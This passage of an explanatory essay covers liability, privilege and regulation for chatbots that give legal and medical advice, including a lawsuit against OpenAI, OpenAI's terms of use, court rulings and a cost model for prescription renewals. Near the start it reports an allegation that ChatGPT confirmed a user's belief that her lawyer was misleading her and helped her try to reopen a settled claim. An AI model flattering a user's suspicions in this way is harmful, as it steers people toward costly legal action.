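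A pending case may test this for language models. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois for $10 million. It alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence and helped the woman who cited "Carr v. Gateway" try to reopen a claim she had settled. According to the complaint, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it, and ChatGPT confirmed her suspicion that he was misleading her. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit. Nippon Life is the company she sued, so even if it wins, the case wouldn't establish that users can recover their losses from bad advice.

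Bayles reports that OpenAI added a term in October 2025 that prohibits people from using ChatGPT for legal advice. Mark McCreary, a lawyer who co-chairs his firm's AI practice, expects it to protect the company from liability over people who use ChatGPT after the change. The term does little to protect those users, because many people with legal disputes ask chatbots for help anyway and a term they haven't read won't stop them. It may also leave them to bear any loss from bad advice. The term probably would not bind a third party like Nippon, which never agreed to it.

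Courts disagree about whether conversations with chatbots are confidential, too. In February 2026, a New York judge ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude was not his attorney. Judges in Michigan and Colorado have since protected the chatbot material of people representing themselves, and the Michigan judge reasoned that chatbots are "tools, not persons". A person who tells a chatbot the weak points of their case can't be sure that the other side won't see them.

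In the UK, a saver who follows a regulated financial adviser's bad recommendation may have ways to seek compensation that a ChatGPT user does not, because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not regulate general-purpose chatbots.

The US Federal Trade Commission may be able to act without deciding whether a chatbot is an adviser or a tool, because it enforces general rules against unfair and deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The investigation hasn't established that either company broke the law. Such a case might change how the companies behave without compensating people who followed bad advice.

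### Whether strict rules leave people with no help

Strict rules protect people from bad advice, but they can also take away the only advice a person has. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the US, reported in 2022 that people made 1.9 million requests for help a year and that half were turned down for lack of resources. David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, accepts that licensing exists to keep quality high, but warns that it can also protect lawyers' earnings. He thinks policymakers should consider people who, without an imperfect tool, would face a bank or a corporate landlord alone. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts replies that "access to bad legal help isn’t really access to justice".

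Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on how bad the help is. Souza's reply is strongest when the advice leaves people worse off than no advice would, for example by encouraging them to reopen a settled case. It is weaker when a tenant learns from a chatbot that only a court can order an eviction.

Doctronic makes the same argument about medicine. Not taking drugs as prescribed leads to about 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and Pavelle attributes around 30% of the problem to renewals. If renewals accounted for the same share of deaths, that would be about 37,500 a year. This is probably too high, since missing a renewal is more dangerous for some drugs than others, and the 30% figure comes from a company that sells renewals. But even a small fraction of that number would make delay seriously harmful.

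Some rules also take away more help than others. A ban on answering legal or medical questions would take help away from everyone who has nobody else to ask. A limit on what the system may do takes away much less. In phase 1, a patient in Utah could still renew a prescription online for $4, although a physician checked every request. Checking every request becomes harder as use grows, because it takes up the physicians' time that the system is supposed to save.

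Liability can also make a service more expensive or force it to close. Suppose one automated prescription renewal in 100,000 causes serious harm, and each case costs $1 million in compensation. The average cost is $10 a renewal, more than the $4 the patient pays, so a company that had to pay in full would raise its price or close. If only one renewal in a million caused such harm, the average cost would be $1 and the service could survive. Full liability would therefore remove the more dangerous system and keep the safer one, which is usually what a regulator wants. But if patients who lost the first system stopped taking their blood pressure pills, more than one in 100,000 of them might come to serious harm.
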